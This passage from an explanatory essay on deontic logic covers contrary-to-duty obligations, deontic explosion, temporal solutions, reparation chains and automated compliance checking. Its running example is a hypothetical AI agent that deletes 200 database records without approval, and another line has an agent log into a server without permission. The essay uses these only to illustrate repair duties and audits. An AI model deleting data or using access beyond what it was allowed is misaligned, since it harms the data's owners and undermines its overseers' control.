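- (c) If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction.
- (d) If q is obligatory in context p, then "if p, then q" is obligatory in every wider context.
- (e) If q is obligatory in a context, it stays obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

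The conditions clash in Jones's three worlds, as the student paper already showed, though each looks reasonable on its own. If Jones ought to go, then he ought to go or tell, and he ought to go or keep quiet. Condition (e) keeps both duties in force when he stays at home, because he can still fulfil each of them. If he isn't going, though, they amount to a duty to tell and a duty to keep quiet. By (c) he ought to do both at once, which (a) rules out.

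Carmo and Jones replied by weakening (c) so that it combines two duties only when someone can fulfil both. Kjos-Hanssen showed in 2017 that this doesn't help, because the proof in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* doesn't use (c). Applied to the database agent, with n for "the agent makes no unapproved deletion" and w for "it wipes the backups", the proof takes five lines and assumes only that all four combinations of n and w are possible.

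| Obligatory | In the context | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| n | every world | rule 1 |
| n | n or not w | from the line above, by (e) |
| n or w | every world | from the line above, by (d) |
| n or w | not n | from the line above, by (e) |
| w | not n | from the line above, by (b) |

So an agent that has deleted records without approval ought to wipe the backups. The same proof with "it keeps the backups" in place of w shows that it ought to keep them. Logicians call this deontic explosion, where one breach makes any unrelated thing obligatory. Benzmüller and colleagues translated the 2013 version into a form that automated theorem provers can use, and proved that the translation is exact. That version has conditions (b), (d) and (e), so a prover using it could derive the explosion too.

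Carmo and Jones published a further revision in 2022, *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised*. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that a milder explosion remains. The proof uses (b), (e) and a condition (f). Under (f), a proposition that is obligatory in each of two contexts is also obligatory in the two combined.

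In the exam example, James's grade ought to be A if it is A or B, and C if it is C or D. Only A satisfies "A or C" within the first pair, and only C does within the second, so (b) makes "A or C" obligatory in both cases. By (f), it is obligatory given that the grade is anything from A to D. Now suppose James can't get an A. "A or C" is still possible, so by (e) it is still obligatory, and by (b) he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B.

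The same argument applies to the database agent's four traces, which have the same letters in the same order. Given a choice between A and B, the agent ought to follow A, and between C and D it ought to follow C. It follows that an agent that has deleted the records ought to follow trace C, where it notifies the owner without restoring anything, although restoration is possible and better. Forbidding the repair is a serious failure in a logic of secondary duties.

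The paper also shows that the explosion is complete under conditions (a), (b), (d) and (e). If a proposition is obligatory in some context, violating it there makes every proposition that is still possible obligatory.

Adding the original (c) gives the full 1997 system, and Kjos-Hanssen classified all of its models with finitely many worlds into three kinds. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, the only obligatory propositions are those already true throughout the context. In the third, a single world is forbidden and the only duty is to avoid it. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Deontic*, compares this third kind to the computer game Snake, where the aim is to stay alive. The 1997 system therefore can't express rule 1 in a model of our four traces, because rule 1 forbids three of them.

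Kjos-Hanssen checked all the 2026 results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies each step by computer, so the only open question is which condition to give up. The best candidate is (e). It is the same compromise that van der Torre and Tan found inadequate in 2000, and it fails for the same reason, because each proof first weakens a duty to an either/or and then applies the weaker duty in a context where someone has already violated the original one. A ranking avoids this problem because "no deletion, or wiped backups" holds in the best worlds overall but needn't hold in the best worlds where the agent has deleted something.

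Kjos-Hanssen's 2017 repair moves towards a ranking of worlds. It gives each context a set of ideal worlds and makes obligatory whatever holds in all of them. When the context narrows, any ideal worlds still in it remain the ideal ones, and other worlds become ideal only if none are left. Carmo and Jones had argued that the key to secondary duties is what is settled, whereas Prakken and Sergot thought it was a preference ordering. On Kjos-Hanssen's account, an ordering of worlds emerges from treating each context as a settled fact.

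The explosion therefore doesn't refute Carmo and Jones's main idea. We can keep their actual and ideal duties and use the ranking of Jones's four worlds to determine what is obligatory in each context. As before, Jones then ideally ought to go and tell his neighbours, and actually ought to keep quiet.

### Norms as rules

All of these systems treat "Jones ought to go" as a statement that a set of worlds makes true or false. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, instead treats a norm as a rule that, like a command, is neither true nor false. The rule takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

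Jones must go, he must tell them if he goes, and he must not tell them if he doesn't go. Given the input that he doesn't go, the simplest version of the logic produces the obligations to go and not to tell. These don't contradict each other, and Jones gets the duty not to tell, which a ranking alone couldn't give him. The result is still somewhat odd, because the two outputs combine into a duty to go without telling them. If we also let outputs serve as new inputs, the duty to go produces a duty to tell, and the contradiction returns. Versions that allow this need a further constraint to keep the output consistent.

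Another option is to let some rules defeat others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Bonevac's 1998 system, which gives factual detachment priority over deontic detachment. In the promise example, someone who breaks the promise ought to apologize, and the competing conclusion that they ought not to apologize no longer follows. The encyclopedia raises the concern that this treats a violated duty as if something had overridden it, which makes a breach harder to distinguish from an exception.

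In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, Mario Piazza and Andrea Sabatini attach two lists to each rule, one of what must follow from the facts for the rule to apply and one of what must not. One of their examples is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes of Jewish prayer, unless it is night. Night is an exception, so it goes on the second list. Listing exceptions separately lets the system distinguish them from secondary duties.

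Rules have a practical advantage over rankings, because laws and company policies already consist of rules, and nobody has to compare whole worlds. But someone has to write each secondary duty separately, and the rules don't explain why restoring the records is the next best thing to not deleting them. Someone also still has to choose which facts count as inputs. If Jones's intention to stay at home counts, he acquires the duty to keep quiet while he could still go and help.

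## Solutions that use time and settled facts

One way to choose the facts is to count only those that nobody can change any more. On this proposal, every obligation holds at a particular time. The primary duty holds as long as someone can still fulfil it. Once the violation is settled, meaning that it happens in every course of events that is still possible, the primary duty lapses and the secondary duty begins. For example, you ought to keep your promise until it is too late to keep it, and after that you ought to apologize.

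Patricia Greenspan tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by explicitly using the time at which an "ought" holds, according to *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, a history of the idea from 1951 to 1981. Castañeda distinguished that time from when the required action must happen and when someone states the "ought". If you promise on Monday to meet a friend on Friday, you have the duty on Monday but can only fulfil it on Friday.

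### Duties on a timeline

Loewer and Belzer give the proposal a precise form. A history is a complete course of events. At any time t, many histories share the actual past and differ only in what comes next. They define two notions:

- p is settled at t if p is true in every history that shares the actual past up to and including t.
- p is obligatory at t, written Oₜp, if p is true in all the best of those histories.

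The ranking of histories never changes, but the best ones become unreachable as people make mistakes. Loewer and Belzer compare values and facts to vectors whose sum is the actual obligation. The definition makes precise Mott's view that our duties depend on the best world we can still reach.

It also allows factual detachment in Decew's restricted form, where the condition must be settled and not merely true. Loewer and Belzer add that q must still be possible and that no other relevant fact may change the verdict. They illustrate the second condition with an inheritance case. A valid will was a reason for Riggs to inherit from his grandfather, but the court refused to let him because he had murdered his grandfather. Similarly, the database agent ought to restore a record it has wrongly deleted, but perhaps not if the customer has since asked the company to erase it.

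The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes a broken promise using the logic from Rönnedal's *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox* (2018). On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday whether or not you help. On Monday you ought to keep the promise, so you ought not to apologize on Saturday. On Friday you break it, and from then on you ought to apologize on Saturday. The two duties about Saturday are incompatible, but they never hold at the same time. You also never have a duty to both keep the promise and apologize for breaking it, so the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise. The solution needs the extra assumption that the rule about apologizing is still in force on Friday.

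The database agent's rules work the same way. Suppose the agent deletes 200 records without approval at 14:00. Suppose also that the company has the earlier rules about certifying that the records are intact, and that the certificate is due at 18:00.

| Time | What is settled | Duties in force |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | the agent has made no unapproved deletion so far | delete nothing without approval; issue the certificate at 18:00 |
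| 14:01 | the agent deleted 200 records at 14:00 | restore them by 15:00; delete nothing more without approval; do not issue the certificate |
| 15:01 | the agent did not restore them in time | notify the owner; delete nothing more without approval; do not issue the certificate |

Deontic detachment is now safe because it gives the agent a duty to certify only while the agent can still have a clean record at 18:00.

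By 14:01 the agent no longer has a duty not to delete those 200 records at 14:00, because they are deleted in every history still open. This doesn't excuse the deletion, since we can still say that the agent had that duty at 13:59 and deleted them. Loewer and Belzer use Richmond Thomason's distinction between deliberation, where we ask what to do next, and judgment, where we assess what someone did. Their definition of Oₜ suits deliberation, and an agent needs it to choose its next action. But it sounds terrible in judgment, because it makes whatever is settled obligatory, including past murders. They therefore add a second operator for judgment, which anyone holding the agent to account needs. It uses the best histories that were open at an earlier time.

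### When the secondary duty comes before the breach

In Loewer and Belzer's version of Chisholm's story, Arabella should buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and then call to say she is coming. By the time she might call, it is settled whether she has a ticket. Chisholm's Jones has to decide whether to tell his neighbours he is coming before it is settled whether he goes. Suppose he must decide at noon and leave at one o'clock. At noon he can still go, so he ought to go and he ought to tell them. He acquires a duty not to tell them only at one o'clock, when the time for deciding that has passed. If he tells them at noon and then stays at home, he has done what he ought to have done at noon and brought about the worst of the four outcomes.

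The usual reply is that Jones can still comply, so his duty at noon is to go and to tell them. Prakken and Sergot support this by distinguishing objective from subjective settledness. Someone who is determined to put up a fence still has a duty not to have one. This avoids the objection, which Carmo and Jones face, that a decision alone would cancel a duty.

That seems right about Jones's own duty, but it doesn't help a friend who knows he won't go and wants to limit the damage. The friend might reasonably say, "Then you ought not to tell them you're coming." On Saint Croix and Thomason's account, saying that Jones won't go rules out the possibilities in which he goes, and the "ought" that follows applies to those that remain. They show that "if" must narrow the options in the same way. If we instead went to the most similar world in which Jones doesn't help, but left all his options open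 there, the secondary duty would be false and the useless conditional "If Jones does not help his neighbours, he ought to help them" would be true.

So both "oughts" are legitimate, and the difficulty is deciding who may treat a future breach as given. A supervisor can reasonably plan for an agent's likely disobedience, but an agent that planned for its own could excuse itself from any duty it expected to violate.

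Rule-writers can sometimes avoid the problem by rewording the rule. Suppose a company requires an agent to back up records before deleting them without approval. While the agent can still avoid the deletion, its duty is not to delete. Once the deletion is unavoidable, it is too late for a backup, so the duty to back up never takes effect. A rule requiring a backup before every deletion would work, because it doesn't depend on a breach. Where no such rewording is possible, the logic must handle duties that fall before the breach as well as after it. *Temporal deontic logic for the generalised chisholm set of contrary to duty* (Gabbay, 2012) presents a logic for chains of duties in which each act may come before or after the previous one, using an operator for "yesterday".

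### When both duties apply at the same moment

Forrester's gentle murder is harder for these solutions to handle. Before the killing, you can still refrain, so your duty is not to kill. Afterwards, it is settled both that you killed and whether you did it gently. Prakken and Sergot point out that there is no moment in between when the secondary duty, to kill gently if you kill, could take effect.

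Their holiday cottage example raises the same problem without involving any action. The cottage rules ban fences and also require any fence to be white. An inland owner with a brown fence violates both rules at once for as long as the fence stands.

A temporal logic doesn't give us both duties, whether or not it counts the present as settled. On Loewer and Belzer's definition the present is settled, so if there is a fence now, every open history has a fence now, and the owner can't have a duty not to have one now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the rules about dogs and warning signs still lead to a contradiction in Rönnedal's logic. The ban on dogs and the presence of a dog are enough to produce one, because if the dog's presence is settled, the logic implies that the dog ought to be there.

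In van Eck's 1982 system, open histories need only share the past before t, so the present is still open and the ban on fences still holds. But because the fence isn't settled, we keep the conditional duty without being able to infer from it that the owner ought to have a white fence.

Prakken and Sergot accept that result. They see a secondary duty as always tied to its context, so "if there is a fence, it must be white" applies to the owner without ever becoming an unconditional duty. They see no reason to call one duty "actual" and the other merely "ideal", since both apply to the situation. This view is consistent and fits how such regulations work, but it relies entirely on the ranking and makes no use of time.

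A defender of the temporal solution can try asking what the owner can still do. Gabbay and Straßer note in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic* that people can remove a fence but can't undo a murder, and that this difference may matter in a long chain of violations. Suppose it is Monday and a contractor can't remove the fence until Wednesday. Then it is settled that the fence will stand until Wednesday. The owner ought to have it removed that day and, if possible, paint it white in the meantime. These duties concern different days, so they don't conflict.

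This works only because of the delay. An owner who could remove the fence this afternoon would never have an unconditional duty to paint it, though the colour rule is surely meant to cover owners who could take their fences down but don't.

### Duties that lapse and duties that persist

The fence example also shows that some primary duties survive their own violation. If you miss a noon meeting, the duty to be there at noon lapses and you can only apologize or reschedule, but if you miss the due date on a debt, you still owe the money. An agent that logged in to a server without permission ten minutes ago can't undo that access, but it can end it by logging out, and it has a duty to do so.

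Settledness explains much of this difference. A duty lapses when no open history fulfils it. On 2 June, a debtor can no longer pay by 1 June but can still pay. A debt with a deadline therefore contains a duty to pay by that date, which lapses once the date passes, and a duty to pay, which does not.

A duty can also end while the required act is still possible. France's duty to keep its agents on Hao, for example, ended when the term expired. Loewer and Belzer give the example of their duty to finish their article by 1 August 1981, which ended when the editor extended the deadline. An agent can't tell that such a duty has ended just from what is physically possible. It has to learn this from the rule or from whoever has authority over it.

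*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) extends a framework for data-usage policies so that software can check whether an obligation is active, fulfilled, violated or expired at a given time. An obligation counts as violated if the deadline has passed and nobody has performed the action. This helps find breaches, but the label "violated" doesn't by itself show whether the action is still due.

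Rule 2 for the database agent has this gap. At 15:01 the agent can no longer restore the records within an hour of deleting them. On a literal reading of the rule, the duty to restore has lapsed, and the agent only has to notify the owner. The company almost certainly still wants its records back, so it should state in the rule that the agent must restore the records, that it has an hour to do so, and that missing the deadline doesn't end the duty.

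An agent can cause harm by misjudging whether a duty persists after it has been broken. If it treats a persisting duty as lapsed, it may report its unauthorized access but stay logged in. If it treats a lapsed duty as persisting, it may apply a price update due at 09:00 at 11:00 instead and overwrite newer prices.

Persisting duties also bring back the pragmatic oddity, which the temporal solution avoided only by letting the primary duty lapse. If the ban on fences stays in force alongside the colour rule, the two must not combine into a duty to have no fence and a white fence. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, allow two obligations to combine only when neither depends on the violation of the other, so the owner has both duties separately but not the impossible combined duty.

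A breach should also leave unrelated duties in force, and putting times on obligations doesn't guarantee this. In an example from Prakken and Sergot, you ought to go to your neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay your taxes. Once you miss the party, the histories that were best are no longer open, so others become best, and the definition doesn't ensure that you pay your taxes in all of them. Prakken and Sergot argue that the new best histories should resemble the old ones as closely as possible. That requirement concerns how histories are ranked, which is one reason to combine time with preferences, as *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan 1998) does.

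Solutions that use time therefore resolve the cases where the breach is over before the repair is due, including the broken promise, Arabella's ticket and the database agent's three rules. They give a defensible answer about what Jones himself ought to do at noon, but not about what to advise him if he is certain to stay at home. They don't resolve the gentle murder or the white fence, where a logic has to keep the violated duty and the secondary duty in force at the same time.

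## Reparation chains and how they are computed

A reparation chain keeps both duties in force by making them parts of a single norm. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced the connective ⊗ to write such norms. The norm a ⊗ b ⊗ c makes a obligatory. If the agent violates a, it ought to do b, and doing b compensates for the violation. If it violates b too, it ought to do c, but nothing compensates for violating c because it is the last element.

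The holiday cottage rules are written as "no fence ⊗ white fence". An owner with a brown fence violates both duties for as long as the fence stands, because violating one duty in the chain brings the next into force without cancelling the one violated.

### How to read a chain

Let n stand for "the agent makes no unapproved deletion", r for "it restores the deleted records within an hour" and o for "it notifies the owner". The three database rules form the chain n ⊗ r ⊗ o. Suppose the agent deletes 200 records without approval at 14:00 and doesn't restore them:

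| Event | n | r | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59: no deletion yet | in force | not in force | not in force |
| 14:00: agent deletes 200 records | violated | in force | not in force |
| 15:00: the hour ends without a restoration | violated | violated | in force |
| 15:05: agent notifies the owner | violated | violated, compensated | fulfilled |

If the agent had restored the records at 14:40, it would have compensated for the deletion, and the duty to notify would never have come into force. If it had neither restored them nor notified the owner, it would have reached the end of the chain with an uncompensated violation. In this table, n covers only one deletion, so the company needs a copy of the chain for each further deletion it wants to forbid.

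The order matters because each duty after the first applies only when the agent violates the one before it. If the company wrote r ⊗ n instead, restoring would be the primary duty, and an agent that deleted a table and restored it 40 minutes later would have fully complied.

A chain also differs from a duty to do "n or r". Under that duty, an agent could delete any records without doing wrong, provided it restored them in time. Governatori and Rotolo paraphrase b ⊗ c as "b, or if not b, then c", but they call this only an approximation, because in classical logic the paraphrase is equivalent to "b or c", which leaves out the preference for b.

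Two chains that list the same obligations in opposite orders come close to expressing a free choice between them. In one example, John eats a cake that his mother was keeping for guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologize. The two chains put buying and apologizing in opposite orders, so doing either one repairs a failure to do the other.

If an element appears twice in a chain, we can drop the later occurrence. For example, a ⊗ b ⊗ a ⊗ c means the same as a ⊗ b ⊗ c, because an agent that reaches the second a has already violated a. This applies only when the two elements are identical. "Restore within an hour" and "restore within a day" are different elements, so a company can put the second after the first to keep restoration due after the first deadline passes.

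### Joining separate norms

Rule books often state a duty and its repair separately, as the database rules do. Governatori and Rotolo's main inference rule joins them. Write a norm's conditions to the left of an arrow and its duty to the right, with Γ and Δ for any lists of further conditions:

from Γ ⇒ a and Δ, ¬a ⇒ b, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ a ⊗ b

A more general version of the rule extends existing chains. It takes two steps to turn the database rules into one norm:

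| Norm | Justification |
|---|---|
| ⇒ n | rule 1 |
| ¬n ⇒ r | rule 2 |
| ¬n, ¬r ⇒ o | rule 3 |
| ⇒ n ⊗ r | from rules 1 and 2 |
| ⇒ n ⊗ r ⊗ o | from n ⊗ r and rule 3 |

The last line makes the other four redundant. A norm is redundant if it has the same conditions as a chain and requires only the first part of that chain. It is also redundant if it adds the condition that the agent has violated the first part, and then requires what comes next. We should discard redundant norms only after making every possible join, because a redundant norm can still combine with another norm to form a new chain, as an example from Governatori and Rotolo shows.

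One breach can start several chains. If the agent must also log any unapproved deletion, the chain n ⊗ "log it" applies alongside n ⊗ r ⊗ o, and after an unapproved deletion the agent must both log it and restore the records. If two norms require opposite repairs, as in a ⊗ b and a ⊗ ¬b, Governatori and Rotolo drop both repairs and keep a as a duty with no repair.

Once the joins are complete, Governatori and Rotolo classify situations in three ways. A situation is ideal for a norm if it doesn't violate the primary duty, sub-ideal if it violates the primary duty but fulfils a repair, and non-ideal if it violates the whole chain. Trace A is ideal, B and C are sub-ideal, and D is non-ideal. Sub-ideal is close to what later work calls weak compliance. The definitions don't rank B above C, although restoring the records is better than only reporting their loss. Governatori and Rotolo leave degrees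 of violation to future work.

The classification also gives a strange result when a repair is conditional. Suppose the agent has to restore records only if there is a backup. Joining the rules gives "backup ⇒ n ⊗ r", but rule 1 also applies when there is no backup, so it isn't redundant and stays in the system as a norm without a repair. An agent that deletes records and restores them from the backup then counts as non-ideal, just like one that deletes them and doesn't restore them. The company can avoid this by splitting rule 1 into two norms, one for when there is a backup and one for when there isn't.

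In Chisholm's example, Jones's duty to go and his duty not to tell if he stays at home combine into g ⊗ ¬t. The other conditional, g ⇒ t, stays separate and applies only to situations in which he goes. If he stays at home, the best he can still reach is a sub-ideal situation in which he keeps quiet, so he ought to keep quiet. There is no contradiction because the system derives duties by looking for an acceptable way to complete the situation as it stands. Once Jones has stayed at home, no completion can include his going, so g ⇒ t never applies.

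The gentle murder example becomes ¬k ⊗ m, which means "don't kill, or else kill gently." If someone kills, the system implies that the killing ought to be gentle. But Forrester's derivation of a contradiction also needs the premise that killing gently is a kind of killing, which the system can't express. Although Governatori and Rotolo don't consider this limitation a real problem, the contradiction disappears here because of it, not because of anything special about ⊗.

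### Facts, rules and priorities

The 2006 system leaves genuine conflicts between norms to other methods. Later versions put chains inside defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. The input, called a theory, consists of facts, rules and priorities between rules. Some rules impose duties, and others, such as the rule that a person under 18 is a minor, classify facts. The output is the set of duties in force, with a proof of each.

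In an example from *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, vehicles must stop at a red light, but a vehicle may go through in an emergency. The second rule has priority, so an ambulance that goes through a red light on an emergency call violates nothing.

We derive a duty by finding a rule for it whose conditions hold, then checking that every rule for the opposite either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, neither duty follows.

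To derive b from a rule with the chain a ⊗ b, we need three things before we consider any opposing rules:

1. The rule's own conditions hold.
2. We have already derived that a is obligatory.
3. We have already derived that a is false.

This is a restricted form of factual detachment, because the fact has to be proved and has to violate a duty that is in force. If the theory doesn't prove that the agent made an unapproved deletion, there is no duty to restore anything.

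The second condition is what separates an exception from a breach. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's record without approval, and the customer then asks the company to erase it. The company has a rule that the agent must not restore a record after such a request, and this rule has priority over the chain n ⊗ r ⊗ o. The theory then gives these results:

- The agent still had a duty not to delete the record, and has violated it.
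- It has no duty to restore the record, because the stronger rule forbids that.
- It has no duty to notify the owner, because this would require a violated duty to restore.

The company probably doesn't want the last result, since the owner never hears about the unapproved deletion. The exception to one element disables everything after it in the chain. Adding the chain n ⊗ o would fix this.

A rule's conditions can include duties, so its author can choose to allow deontic detachment in a particular case. We could write Jones's second rule as "if Jones ought to go, he ought to tell them". If he stays at home, this rule conflicts with the second element of g ⊗ ¬t. If neither the rule nor the chain has priority, he has no duty either way about telling them. If the chain has priority, he ought not to tell them.

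Two duties can both be in force even when they conflict. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss a case about a company that planned to use two ships, the *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. The second ship sank, and the company could no longer fulfil both. The court held it in breach of the contract it dropped and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins write each contract as "perform ⊗ pay damages". Both duties to perform are in force, and the company owes damages under whichever contract it doesn't perform.

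One attraction of this approach is its speed, which matters for an agent that has to work out its duties again after every action. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, combined chains of duties with ordered lists of permissions and showed that the logic has linear complexity, so doubling the size of a theory roughly doubles the time needed to compute its conclusions.

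Some versions of the logic add a principle called rule conversion. It implies that if bicycles count as vehicles and John ought to buy a bicycle, then he ought to buy a vehicle. It also turns a duty to kill gently into a duty to kill, so an author who uses it has to deal with Forrester's paradox again.

### The pragmatic oddity

If p stands for keeping a promise and s for apologizing, the chain p ⊗ s gives both duties to someone who breaks the promise. Combining them produces a single duty to keep the promise and apologize for not keeping it, which nobody can fulfil. Prakken and Sergot first described this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity.

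Never combining duties would solve the problem but would also block useful inferences. An agent that ought to restore the records and ought to log out of a server it entered without permission ought to do both. The idea of combining duties only when neither depends on a violation of the other comes from Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre. Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo turned this into a rule about the order of a proof in 2020, in a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings that Liu, Marra and colleagues edited (2021). We may conclude that a and b are jointly obligatory if:

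1. the proof already contains the duty to do a and the duty to do b;
2. "not b" doesn't appear before the duty to do a;
3. "not a" doesn't appear before the duty to do b.

In the promise example, we can't derive the duty to apologize until the proof contains the broken promise, so the third condition always fails. The method also detects indirect cases, where a violation changes someone's legal status and that status creates the second duty. Repairs from separate chains can combine, so the agent has a joint duty to restore the records and log out.

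However, whether a joint duty follows can depend on the order of the steps in the proof. Suppose the agent must notify the owner after an unapproved deletion, and must also send the owner a notice every day. We can combine the duty to notify with the duty not to delete if we derive it from the daily rule before mentioning the deletion, but not if we write down the deletion first. The same rules and facts then give opposite answers, which is unacceptable in software that is supposed to give a definite verdict.

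*Avoiding pragmatic oddity* (2022), by the same three authors, fixed this. To test whether b depends on a violation of a, they remove "not a" from the facts, along with every rule that could establish it, and check whether b is still obligatory. In the example, the daily notice is still due when we remove the deletion, so the two duties can combine, while the promise and the apology still can't. The revised method computes its conclusions in stages, starting from nothing and adding whatever follows from the previous stage. It takes polynomial time, which isn't as good as linear but is still practical.

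### What ⊗ adds to ordinary obligations

Proof rules define how to use chains, but not what makes them true. *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) explains why the usual account, on which something is obligatory only if it is true in all acceptable worlds, doesn't work for chains. Under a ⊗ b, a situation where the agent violates a but does b is still legally acceptable, so a is false in some acceptable world. The account therefore implies that a isn't obligatory, which leaves nothing for b to compensate for.

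They solve this by keeping norms and obligations separate. Each world has a set of sequences, representing the chains in force there, and a set of propositions, representing what is obligatory there. The chain a ⊗ b is true at a world if the sequence "a, then b" is in the first set. Axioms connect the two sets, for example by making the first element of every chain obligatory. Governatori and colleagues proved that several versions of the logic are sound and complete, meaning that their axioms prove exactly the formulas that hold in all the corresponding models. These models are useful for checking axioms, but they don't explain why doing b should make up for violating a, because they only list which chains are in force.

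They also consider two principles for moving along a chain. One requires a violated duty at each step, as the conditions for deriving b above do. The other requires only that the earlier elements are false. In the erasure example, the second principle gives the agent a duty to notify the owner because the record is gone and the agent hasn't restored it, even though the agent had no duty to restore it. The second principle seems better here, but it could also require compensation from someone who had a valid exception and did nothing wrong.

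Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020), asked whether we need ⊗ at all. Lang translates a ⊗ b ⊗ c into ordinary obligations as follows:

Oa ∧ (¬a → Ob) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → Oc)

Lang proved that as long as chains appear only among the assumptions, the translation yields the same duties as the original. So ⊗ is only a convenient shorthand when we want to know what an agent ought to do given certain norms and facts. Answering such questions in Lang's basic system is as hard as checking validity in ordinary propositional logic. This is harder than answering them in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules contain only simple statements, their negations and obligations built from them.

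The translation puts "ought" inside the conditional, as did the natural translation of Chisholm's sentences, which led to a contradiction. This is harmless here because the underlying logic is very weak. The logic lets us replace a statement inside an obligation with a logically equivalent one, but it has neither the inheritance rule nor K. So Lang's result also shows that the consistency of these systems isn't due to ⊗ alone.

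The choice of axioms matters more when we ask which norms follow from other norms. Lang proposes a test called faithfulness, which requires one chain to imply another whenever it produces all the duties that the other does. The basic axioms fail this test for the chains a ⊗ ¬a and a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b. These chains produce the same duties, because b could become due only if a and ¬a were both false, which is impossible. But the basic axioms can't prove that the shorter chain implies the longer one. So no formula built from ordinary obligations can define ⊗ in the basic system.

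Adding further axioms can make ⊗ definable. For example, a chain becomes equivalent to its translation if we add one principle for joining chains and another that turns every obligation into a chain of length one. Lang doubts that this is desirable, because chains would then have no meaning beyond their translations.

A more practical reason to keep ⊗ undefinable is that doing so prevents an agent's good behaviour from creating absurd repair rules. Suppose the agent ought not to delete records and hasn't deleted any. The material conditional "if it deletes records, it ought to wipe the backups" is then trivially true. If chains were equivalent to their translations, "no unapproved deletion ⊗ wipe the backups" would count as one of the company's norms.

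### Repairs, penalties and other duties

In *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, Robaldo and Liga consider defeasible deontic logic the only modern deontic logic that clearly represents penalties. In their example, John must pay Bill rent or else leave the apartment. If the law doesn't specify a penalty for refusing to leave, they add a placeholder, "to be decided", for a judge to fill in. They note that ⊗ represents a penalty as just another obligation, and their own system does the same.

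This makes it hard to tell a penalty from a repair. "No unapproved deletion ⊗ restore the records" has the same form as "no unapproved deletion ⊗ pay a fine", although only the first gets the records back. An agent that treats every fulfilled element as compensation has no reason to prefer one to the other, and it might treat the fine as the price of deleting records. (Whether any compensation excuses a breach is a separate moral and legal question.)

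Some secondary duties are neither repairs nor penalties. After an unapproved deletion, the agent may have to preserve its logs for an investigation, but this doesn't make up for the deletion. The 2006 joining rule would still turn this duty into the chain n ⊗ "preserve the logs". An agent that deletes records and preserves its logs would then count as sub-ideal, at least for that norm. Governatori and colleagues later described compensatory duties as only one kind of contrary-to-duty obligation.

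Defeasible deontic logic can distinguish a duty that compensates for a breach from one that only applies after it, because a rule writer can keep "no unapproved deletion" and "if there is one, preserve the logs" as two separate rules. The agent still has to preserve the logs after an unapproved deletion, but doing so doesn't count as compensation. Robaldo and Liga also recognize this distinction but set it aside for simplicity.

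Penalties that someone else has to impose are harder to represent. If the penalty is that the company suspends an agent's access to the database, the agent may not have to do anything. A chain can include "the company suspends the agent's access" as its next element, but the notation doesn't show that the duty has passed from the agent to the company.

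## Checking a record of behaviour for violations and repairs

A reparation chain specifies what an agent owes at each stage of a breach. A compliance checker automatically compares a set of norms, such as these chains, with a trace, which is a record of the agent's behaviour. It reports which duties came into force and which of them the agent fulfilled, violated, or violated and then compensated for.

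Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, describes a checker called Regorous, which combines defeasible rules with reparation chains. It goes through a trace one step at a time and does four things at each step:

1. It adds the effects of the latest action to its description of the situation. A new fact replaces any old fact that it contradicts.
2. It derives from the rules which obligations come into force in that situation.
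3. It adds the obligations carried over from the previous step.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the agent has compensated for the violations.

The trace therefore has to contain both the names of actions and the facts the rules depend on, such as whether the database agent had approval for a deletion.

Governatori tested Regorous with a telecommunications company on the complaint-handling section of an Australian consumer code. Writing out the section took 176 rules, 33 of which only defined terms. The checker found breaches in the company's existing processes, including some that its analysts hadn't known about. Checking the largest process, which had 41 tasks, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

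That test covered every way of carrying out each process. Governatori reports in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* that deciding whether a process has even one compliant trace is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An auditor who replays an agent's log has a much easier task, because there is only one trace to check.

### Obligations with deadlines

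A checker also has to know at what point an unfulfilled obligation becomes a violated one. Governatori distinguishes three types of obligation, with examples from the telecommunications code:

| Type | In force | Violated if the required condition is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | at a single step | false at that step | acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately |
| Achievement | over a period | false at every step of the period | acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
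| Maintenance | over a period | false at any step of the period | take no credit action over a disputed amount while the complaint is under investigation |

The complaint-handling section contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones.

To specify an achievement obligation, we must also say whether early performance counts and whether the obligation survives a missed deadline. Early performance counts under an Australian law against money laundering, which lets people report some movements of cash at any time before they happen, but nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. A supplier that misses the two-day deadline for acknowledging a complaint must still acknowledge it, so Governatori calls this obligation "perdurant".

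Rule 1 for the database agent is a maintenance obligation, and rule 2 is an achievement obligation with a deadline of one hour. Rule 3 is also an achievement obligation, but it has no exact deadline. While the log is still running, a checker could never mark rule 3 as violated, because the agent might still notify the owner. We therefore give the agent ten minutes to send the notice.

### Full and weak compliance

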